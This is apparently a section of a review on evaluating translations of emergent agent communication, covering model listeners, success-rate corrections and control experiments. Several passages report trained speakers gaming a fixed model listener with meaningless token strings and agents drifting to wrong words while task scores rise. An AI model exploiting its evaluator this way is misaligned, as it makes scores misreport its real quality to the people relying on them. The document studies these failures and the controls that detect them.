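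*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) studied how a speaker can succeed with a fixed listener by sending nonsense. In its game, the speaker had to tell the listener which of three pictures of coloured shapes to choose. The researchers trained several listeners on human-readable descriptions such as "red square", each using a separate set of games. They then trained a speaker with one listener and tested it with another.

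When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or word fragments) of the original descriptions, it succeeded in 90 per cent of new games with its training listener and 80 per cent with the unfamiliar one. The researchers then let it choose from the 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It succeeded in 94 per cent of new games with its training listener but only 36 per cent with the unfamiliar one, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only 1 per cent of the tokens it sent belonged to the original descriptions. Testing on new pictures, a standard check on what a system has learned, would have missed this failure without a change of listener.

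Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's confidence. The listener gives the three pictures probabilities that add up to 1 for any message, even one with tokens that weren't in its training data. Ideally it would give each picture a third in that case, but it was usually almost certain of one. The speaker's training penalty is −log *L*, where *L* is the probability the listener gives to the target. A meaningless string that makes the listener sure of the target therefore gets as low a penalty as a good description, and there are far more meaningless strings than good descriptions.

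Their remedy is to train against up to 30 listeners at once and use the average of their probabilities:

*L*(*t* | *u*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*ⱼ(*t* | *u*)

Here *t* is the target, *u* the message and *n* the number of listeners. The listeners start from different random settings and learn from different games. Their responses to real descriptions agree, but their responses to nonsense differ.

Suppose a listener model gives the target a probability of 99 per cent after a nonsense string and 95 per cent after "red circle". The penalties are 0.01 and 0.05, so a speaker with only this listener chooses the nonsense string. Now add two listeners that give the target the same probability after "red circle", but after the nonsense string give most of the probability to one of the other two pictures. The target's average probability after the nonsense string falls to about a third, which raises the penalty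 to about 1.1. The penalty for "red circle" is still 0.05, so the speaker now chooses it.

Wang and colleagues found that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners closed as the number of listeners grew. With 30 listeners, 48 per cent of the speaker's tokens came from the original descriptions. They also tested a method that needs less computation, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. This method left the listener overconfident and did not close the gap.

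This experiment had no human participants. The unfamiliar listeners were networks of the same design that had learned from the same kind of descriptions, so agreement among them shows that a message works for more than one network. About half of the best speaker's tokens were still outside the original vocabulary, and people might have found some of its messages strange.

### Later work on training against model listeners

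*Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) also kept its listeners unchanged during training, to prevent private conventions, and rewarded the speaker when one listener identified the target and another did not. When the second listener saw only greyscale pictures, the caption for an item of clothing changed from "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to "yellow". On ordinary photographs the speaker ended up naming only colours, and both listeners did much worse than at the start, though the gap between their scores had grown.

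The aim there was to make the speaker exploit a difference between listeners, but the result is also a reason not to rely on any single fixed listener. Freezing a listener stops it from adapting to the speaker, but the speaker can still adapt to it. A translator tuned against a listener with poor colour vision would probably learn to leave colours out, and people would lose information they could have used.

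Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, trained a speaker with many different listeners and had it learn to predict each one's reactions from only a few rounds of play. A listener that had never seen the instruction to cool a wine bottle might go to the microwave, and the speaker would then switch to "walk to the fridge". Human listeners also differ in what they know. But the listeners in this study were all networks of one design, and the researchers created the differences by choosing what each one trained on, so the listeners show only the kinds of misunderstanding the researchers thought of.

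Training with a single model listener can be enough in some conditions. The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained this way later communicated successfully with people. Unlike the speaker of Wang and colleagues, it could already write English and learned only to prefer some of its own descriptions to others. This probably made nonsense less likely than in a free search through 51,000 tokens.

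### General language models as listeners

Large language models are trained on far more English than the small networks in these experiments, so they might make better stand-ins for human listeners. Carmeli and colleagues compared four of them with 15 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o described one of ten computer-generated flags, and each listener tried to pick it out. In the plain-language condition, GPT-4o could use up to five words. In the concise condition, it first invented a compact vocabulary for the ten flags, which the listeners did not see, and then named the target in a single word.

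| Listener | Plain description | One invented word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Pixtral | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Average of four models | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Given the same plain descriptions, one model was almost perfect and another failed more than half the time, where guessing would succeed one time in ten. The four models' average is close to the human score in both conditions, but this depends on which models the researchers included. Without Pixtral, the average for plain descriptions would have been above 0.9.

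GPT-4o's lead over people grew from 12 points to 28 when the messages moved away from ordinary English. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that it may be better at the task, or that it may find it easier to read messages from a sender with a similar design. Qwen2-VL's results support the second explanation. It was almost as good as GPT-4o with plain English, but it lost 45 points with the invented words, while GPT-4o lost 26. GPT-4o's copies had not practised with each other, but they share all their training, so a copy of the sender may have some of the advantages of a co-trained listener. A developer who wants to know how people would understand a message should at least avoid using the model that wrote it as the judge.

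The human scores come from only 15 people, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, and the best of them may well read better than these, but GPT-4o's lead showed that a model can read better without reading the way people do.

Weaker models can be useless as listeners even in very simple games. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (2025) uses records of people describing one of three colours to a partner. The human partners chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, with 83 per cent when the colours were close and 97 per cent when they were far apart. Janus, a model with a billion parameters, scored 36 per cent, near chance, and did hardly any better when the colours were far apart. With such a listener, a translator would score near chance however good the translations were.

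### Agreement on individual messages

Two listeners can have the same average accuracy and still misunderstand different messages. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, tested for this using people's descriptions of 12 abstract tangram shapes from earlier games. New participants read the transcript of one game and tried to identify the shape after each description. Four openly available models did the same.

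When people and models both read the descriptions in their original order, the correlation between a model's success and people's success on individual descriptions ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 across models. The correlation between two halves of the human participants was 0.42. That figure is modest, partly because each half was small, but the models fell well short of it. Someone using one of these models to find the translations that confuse people would miss many of them and flag others that people understand.

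The trial also shows that a general model can change how it interprets messages without further training. With no earlier rounds in their input, the models did only slightly better than chance, while people did fairly well from the start. When the models saw earlier rounds from the same game along with the correct answers, most reached a success rate of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 when the rounds came from other games. The models had therefore picked up the conventions of one particular pair of players, much as a person does over repeated rounds. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because participants were told whether they were right but not what the correct answer was after a mistake. A developer who wants to know how a newcomer would understand a translation should therefore show a language model each message without the history of the game.

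### How far a model's ranking can be trusted

Wright and Suhr's comparison is newer and larger, though its model listener, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, is from 2025. The speaker saw a photograph with a box around one object and described the object. People heard the description in a synthetic voice and clicked on what they thought it meant. The model listener drew a box, which counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. The untrained speaker was Molmo, an open model that accepts pictures and text. The researchers trained further versions of it with two kinds of listener, a general model (also Molmo) and a model they had fitted to recordings of people's eye movements.

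| Descriptions | People correct (%) | Qwen correct (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained speaker | 75.2 | 45.7 | 15.4 |
| Trained on the general listener's success | 86.0 | 61.9 | 18.1 |
| Trained on the gaze listener, rewarded if it ever looked at the target | 80.0 | 51.8 | 9.5 |
| Trained on the gaze listener, rewarded for words up to its first look | 73.3 | 54.2 | 4.2 |
| Written by people | 92.5 | 89.0 | 3.4 |

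Qwen came within 4 points of people on human-written descriptions but was 19 to 30 points behind on the machine-written ones in the table. Its stricter rule for success cannot explain the whole difference, because the rule applied to both kinds of description. Qwen's scores would therefore have made the speakers look much less intelligible than they were, whereas co-trained listeners make speakers look more intelligible than they are. The effect was even stronger in another listener, CogVLM-Grounding, which mostly failed on long descriptions. The researchers suspect that its training favoured short human phrases. A model listener could also underrate translations that do not read like human phrases.

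Qwen put the speakers in roughly the right order. Across the nine machine speakers, the correlation between its success rates and people's is about 0.81, close to the figure for the fixed listener of 2020. But the order was wrong in places that matter. To choose speakers that are both clear and brief, Wright and Suhr combine success *A* and length *L* in one distance from human-written descriptions:

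*d* = √( [(*A*ₕ − *A*) / (*A*ₕ − *A*₀)]² + [(*L* − *L*ₕ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₕ)]² )

The subscript h marks the values for human descriptions, and the subscript 0 marks those for the untrained speaker. A term counts as zero if the speaker beats the human value. Human descriptions therefore have a distance of 0, and the untrained speaker has a distance of √2, about 1.41.

With Qwen as the listener, the best speaker was the one rewarded for words up to the first look, with a distance of 0.81. With people, its distance was 1.11, and they understood it slightly less often than they did the untrained speaker. The best speaker for people, with a distance of 0.88, was the one rewarded if the gaze listener ever looked at the target, so a developer relying on Qwen would have released the wrong speaker. If two translators differ greatly in quality, a model listener will probably pick the better one, but if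 they are close or differ in style, people need to decide.

### Listeners fitted to human behaviour

The gaze listener is the most direct attempt among these studies to make a model respond as people do. It predicts where a person will look after each word of a description, and was trained on 16,982 eye-movement recordings of people listening to descriptions of 1,799 objects. On new recordings, its final predicted look was at the right object 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier model of the same kind.

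Training with a listener model that predicts gaze made speakers much briefer. One version, rewarded for each word that brought the predicted gaze closer to the target, used 4.0 words on average, and people understood it as often as the untrained speaker's 15-word descriptions. Training with the general listener led to the highest success, but with longer descriptions, up to 24 words on average.

Most of the brevity seems to come from rewarding individual words, not from the human data. When the researchers fitted a listener to the same recordings but had it predict only the final look, the speaker it trained wrote 21 words on average. When they asked the general listener for a guess after every word and rewarded each word that brought the guess closer, the speaker used 4.4 words. People understood that speaker 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the speaker trained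 in the same way on gaze, and asked to see the text in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 4. This is modest evidence that the recordings made the descriptions somewhat easier to follow.

The recordings also include only cases in which the person found the right object, and all the descriptions came from people. A model trained on them therefore has no examples of how people go wrong. The model human of Andreas and colleagues has a similar limitation. To predict how people would cope with an odd or misleading translation, a model would have to learn from people's responses to such translations, including their mistakes. Collecting those responses requires the human trials that the model was meant to replace, though perhaps only once for each kind of game.

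## How much of a translation's quality a success rate reveals

A success rate depends on the translation's quality and on the game, including its difficulty, the number of candidates and the listener's skill. The same translation can therefore have very different success rates in two games, and very different translations can have the same rate. A developer can correct for some of these effects with arithmetic, but correcting for the rest requires extra games.

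### The share of the gap recovered

The simplest correction places the score between the floor and the ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The share is 0 for a translation that works no better than a random one and 1 for a translation that works as well as a shared language. In the replayed driving games of Andreas and colleagues, agents earned a reward of 1.35 with random translation, 1.54 with the belief-based translator, and 1.93 when the two agents shared their own code. The belief-based translator therefore recovered 0.19 of the 0.58 gap between random translation and a shared code, or 33 per cent. The table gives the shares for both translators.

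| Measure | Ceiling | Direct translation | Belief-based translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Two agents, own code | 24% | 33% |
| Completion rate | Two agents, own code | 43% | 43% |
| Completion rate | Two people, English | 23% | 23% |

Both translators finished 67 per cent of games, against a floor of 64 per cent. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that they recovered depends on whether the ceiling is the agents' 71 per cent or the people's 77 per cent. Neither ceiling really suits a replay, because the agent alone is responsible for avoiding the other car. Replaying the same recordings with an agent that is told the other car's true position and heading would give a closer ceiling. If even that agent finished only 68 per cent of games, both translators would have recovered three quarters of the gap.

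The choice of ceiling also matters in the reference games. When the belief-based translator translated the bird agents' messages, the model human recovered 56 per cent of the gap up to the agents' own score and 93 per cent of the gap up to its score with people's descriptions. The first figure estimates how much of the agents' information survived translation, while the second compares the translations with ordinary English. With colours the second figure is 109 per cent, so people's descriptions were not an upper limit, and the model human scored higher with the translations.

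These shares look more precise than they are. With only 100 test games, the standard error of a completion rate near 0.67 is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The success rates of the belief-based and random translators differ by only 0.03, and the agents' ceiling is only 0.07 above the floor. Chance could therefore account for all of the first difference and much of the second. Even without chance, the first difference could be anywhere from 29 to 57 per cent of the second, because the published rates are rounded to two decimal places.

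A game-by-game comparison on the same recordings would be more sensitive, but it would not make this difference statistically significant. If each of the 100 games ran once per translator, the best case for the belief-based translator is that it completed three games the random one failed and failed none that the random one completed. A sign test on those three games gives *p* = 0.25. With separate sets of games, a researcher would need about 3,900 games per translator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, roughly ten times as many as Andreas and colleagues collected in total. The rewards may distinguish the translators better, but the researchers do not report how much these varied from game to game.

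### The same bad translation in an easy game and a hard one

Even with unlimited games, the success rate depends on how much the game requires of the translation. A game might have eight objects, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Suppose a translator always gives the right colour but names one of the four shapes at random, so a message that means "red star" may come out as "red circle". The listener chooses by colour first and uses the shape only to choose between candidates of the same colour.

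With two candidates, the game draws the second one at random from the other seven objects. Four of these have the other colour, and the listener then always succeeds. The remaining three share the target's colour. In those rounds the named shape fits the target one time in four and the wrong candidate one time in four. Otherwise it fits neither and the listener guesses, so the listener is right half the time overall. The success rate is

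4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 1/2 = 11/14 ≈ 79 per cent

When all eight objects are candidates, the colour narrows them to four. The listener then picks the one with the named shape, which is the target one time in four.

| Candidates | Success by guessing | Success with the translation | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 79% | 57% |
| 4 | 25% | 49% | 32% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 14% |

The translation is equally bad in every row, but the success rates differ even after subtracting the floor. Identifying one object out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, and the translation always gives only one of them, the colour. With two candidates, one answer is enough, and colour is often the right one.

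A much better translator could also score 79 per cent with two candidates. If it got the whole message right four times in seven and otherwise sent nothing, so that the listener had to guess, its success rate would be 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2. With eight candidates it would score 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/8, or 62.5 per cent, which is two and a half times the score of the translator that garbles shapes. The score also depends on how the listener uses the message. If the listener went by shape first and used colour only to break ties, the translator that garbles shapes would score 68 per cent with two candidates.

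Agents adapt their own codes to undemanding games in the same way. *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (2019) found that when every kind of object was equally common, agents in a simple reference game communicated about only an arbitrary subset of the objects' features. If a code covers colour but not shape, a translation that gives only the colour is perfect. To find out whether the code left out the shape or the translator lost it, a developer can send the original messages to the original partner with all eight candidates. If that partner also succeeds only one time in four, the code left out the shape.

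A code's content may even have no counterpart in ordinary words. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the two-image game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, without any training in naming pictures. When they tested the agents on pairs of random-noise images, the agents still succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second set of agents had trained on a version in which the speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same kind of thing, which should have forced them to communicate about the kind. These agents succeeded in 87 per cent of rounds with noise.

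For more than 99 per cent of the noise pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed when the other image became the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents compare the two inputs instead of naming what is in either. A translation of such a symbol would have to be something like "the one with more of a certain visual quality". A dictionary that translates each symbol as a noun is therefore very unlikely to match the agents' near-perfect score, even if every noun is the best one available.

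### Partners who succeed without messages

In a reference game, a listener who receives no message can only guess. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that communication plays an auxiliary role in richer games, so researchers first have to establish whether the agents use it at all. Communication also plays an auxiliary role in the driving game, as random phrases already gave nine tenths of the completion rate that two agents reached with their own code.

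The usual check is a no-message control, in which the same team plays with the channel closed. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against closing it only at test time. A neural network that has always received messages may fail on blank ones because they are unfamiliar, even if the original messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues advise training one team from scratch with the channel and another without it.

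Closing the channel only at test time can make a translator look better than it is. Suppose a translated team finishes 67 per cent of games and the ceiling is 71 per cent. If a team trained without messages finishes 64 per cent, the translator has recovered 43 per cent of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling. If the developer instead blanks the messages of a team trained with them, and the disruption cuts its success rate to 50 per cent, the same translator appears to have recovered 81 per cent of the gap.

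Lowe and colleagues also separate two things that a working channel requires. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message *m* changes its behaviour compared with a blank message **0**:

‖π(*o*, **0**) − π(*o*, *m*)‖ > 0

Here π is the agent's strategy, *o* is its observation, and the bars measure the distance between its expected courses of action. The two do not always go together, as Lowe and colleagues showed with a simple game in which two agents exchange messages and then each choose one of several actions. A table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. The researchers drew new payoffs for every round and let both agents see them. The agents' payoffs differ, so the game is not strictly cooperative.

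The agents appeared to communicate because their messages revealed something about their own next actions, but this happened even when no partner could use the messages. With real messages, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.20 in games with two actions per agent and 0.54 in games with eight (0 means no relation). When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it, the figures were 0.20 and 0.60. The rewards hardly changed either. In the games with two actions, they were 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

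Lowe and colleagues trace the signals to the design of the network. The parts that chose the action and the message shared their early layers, which learned to sort situations by the best action, so the message came to reflect the action as a by-product. When the researchers gave each part its own network, the relation almost disappeared. To measure what they call the causal influence of communication, they also swapped messages in finished games and checked whether the partner acted differently. The swap had almost no effect in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and in nearly all of the larger ones.

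An interchange test can't measure translation quality in such a game. Even a correct translation, such as "I'm about to take my first action", would leave the team's reward unchanged because the partner ignores messages. The gap between floor and ceiling is 0.01, well inside the margin of error, so dividing by it gives a meaningless share. The translation would still help an engineer predict what the agent was about to do. A person who read it might also act on it, and a team of a person and an agent could then do better than the agents did with their own code.

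Lowe and colleagues consider reward an adequate measure of communication in reference games, where players only send and interpret signals. When players also act on the world, a higher reward may come from better play rather than better communication, as with Toquebiau and colleagues' language-trained agents that had no communication channel. The causal test avoids this problem because it changes only the message, not the player.

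### Right answers from wrong words

The eight-object example suggests making the game require every detail of the message. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used such a game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, and wrong messages still succeeded. In this version of the Lewis signalling game, the sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, which makes 3,125 possible objects. It sends five words from a vocabulary of 25, which has one word for each value of each property. The receiver must reconstruct the whole object.

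Because the researchers defined the language themselves, they could score it directly. The *task score* is the share of properties the receiver reconstructs correctly, and the *language score* is the share of words the sender chooses correctly. Both agents first learned from ten objects with correct messages, which brought both scores to about 65 per cent on objects they had not seen. They then practised together on 30 others. With two standard training methods, both scores rose, but the task score ended higher. Lu and colleagues infer that the receiver rebuilt some objects correctly from wrong words. For one property value, they recorded the sender gradually switching from the correct word, number 22 in the vocabulary, to number 21.

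A receiver that read every word by its official meaning would get a property right exactly when the sender had chosen the right word, so its task score would equal the language score. The difference between the trained receiver's task score and the language score therefore measures how much that receiver makes up for the sender's errors. In most games the language score can't be computed because nobody knows the correct words, but the task score of a listener that has never trained with the speaker is a rough equivalent.

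The same researchers found a larger effect with real sentences. They trained one agent to translate French captions into English and another to translate the English into German, and rewarded both only for the German. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 100, the German rose from 15.7 to 27.1 while the intermediate English fell from 29.4 to 14.5. When the researchers froze the French-to-English agent and trained only the other, the German still reached 22.0, so more than half of the improvement did not require the English to change.

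Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. The participants preferred the sentences from before the joint training in 75 per cent of comparisons when they could see the French, and in 84 per cent when they could not. Judging the English by the German would therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order. The researchers' own training method repeatedly has a copy of the agent imitate a version that has had only brief joint training. It scored 28.3 in German while the English stayed at 29.4, so a high task score does not by itself show that the English has drifted.

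### Weak listeners and resourceful ones

If the listener is a poor reader, a good translation gets a low score. Suppose the listener uses the message in a fraction *a* of rounds and otherwise plays as if it had received none. Let *G* be what a perfect message adds to the score when the listener always uses it, and let *q* be the fraction of that value the translation preserves. Then

score = floor + *a* × *q* × *G*

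The score alone cannot separate the listener's skill from the translator's quality, because a good translation with a weak listener can score the same as a poor translation with a strong one. But if the same listener sets the ceiling by playing with messages known to be good, the ceiling is floor + *a* × *G*, and the translation closes exactly *q* of the gap between floor and ceiling. If a stronger listener sets the ceiling, that share is *a* × *q*. A translation that preserves 80 per cent of the value would then appear to preserve 40 per cent with a listener that uses half its messages.

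The correction is less useful when a model does little better than guessing even with people's descriptions. Janus, the small model, identified colours from those descriptions 36 per cent of the time, less than 3 percentage points above guessing. A translator that recovered half of that gap would score little more than a point above a useless one, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than ten thousand rounds per translator.

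The correction also fails when listeners repair errors. The people who chose the sea on reading "dolphin" inferred more than the word means, but they could not have improved on an accurate description in the same way. Such inferences raise the scores of poor translations without raising the ceiling, so they inflate the share. They succeed less often when there are more candidates, because a loosely related word is then more likely to fit several of them.

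### Messages that are orders

A score also depends on whether the message is a report or an order, such as "Turn Clockwise" in the trial by Cope and McBurney. Even a perfect translation of an order would lose points on a test that asks the listener to guess what the speaker saw. If the test counts only successful moves, "wait" would get full marks as a translation of "I am at the north entrance" if waiting is the right move.

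A researcher can tell the two translations apart by changing the listener's situation, much as Andreas and Klein changed the scene. A person who has already crossed the junction would probably stop if they read "wait" and drive on if they read "I am at the north entrance". If the agent's original partner also drives on when it receives the message after crossing, "wait" is probably the wrong translation.

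People can also understand an order and refuse it. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines positive listening more broadly than earlier work, to include a receiver who processes a message and then rejects it. A driver who reads "Accelerate", sees a pit ahead and brakes has understood the instruction. Braking is a failure of communication under a score based on obedience, even though it may earn a good reward.

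### Controls and the inferences they support

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, which studies language models that exchange internal vectors, includes controls with no message and with a message from a different task. The mismatched message resembles the right one in form but contains nothing about the current task. If the score is the same as with the right message, the receiver was not using the specific content. A translator can be tested the same way, by giving the receiver a fluent translation of a message from another round.

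Running both controls matters because the effects they measure can cancel out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* found that opposing effects can produce similar overall results. Suppose a team finishes 64 per cent of games in silence, 58 per cent with mismatched phrases and 67 per cent with the right ones. The overall gain is only 3 points because the distraction of receiving any phrase lowers the success rate by 6 points, while the right content raises it by 9.

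The translator may also supply the information itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines tools in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. It reports strong performance on a common test of such tools without any access to the internals of the model under study. The descriptions often reflected what the describing model already knew. A translator that sees the speaker's situation, or has learned what usually happens in the game, can likewise pass an interchange test without relying on the message. A developer can check for this by giving the translator everything except the message and rerunning the test.

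| Control | Result | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Team trained from scratch without a channel | Does worse than the team with messages | The messages help, and a translator has a gap to recover |
| Translation of a message from another round | Does worse than the right translation | The listener uses the content of the message |
| Translator that sees the situation but not the message | Does worse than the full translator | Some of the information comes from the agent |
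| Original messages with the original partner, in the same rounds | Succeeds | The information is in the code, so the translator could have passed it on |
| People's own phrases with the same listener | Succeeds | The listener can use good wording, so a shortfall points to the translation |
| More candidates, or reconstruction of the whole object | Score stays high | The translation preserves the details that the easier game did not need |
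| Listener that has never trained with the speaker or the translator | Succeeds | The words work without a private convention |
| Same message with the listener in a new situation | Listener acts as the original partner would | The translation agrees with the original beyond the situation where it was first used |

With model listeners, these controls require only computing time. With people, the order of the conditions matters, because someone who has received several mismatched phrases may stop trusting the accurate ones. Mixing the controls into the same session could therefore lower a good translation's score. Giving the mismatched phrases to a separate group avoids this but requires more participants.
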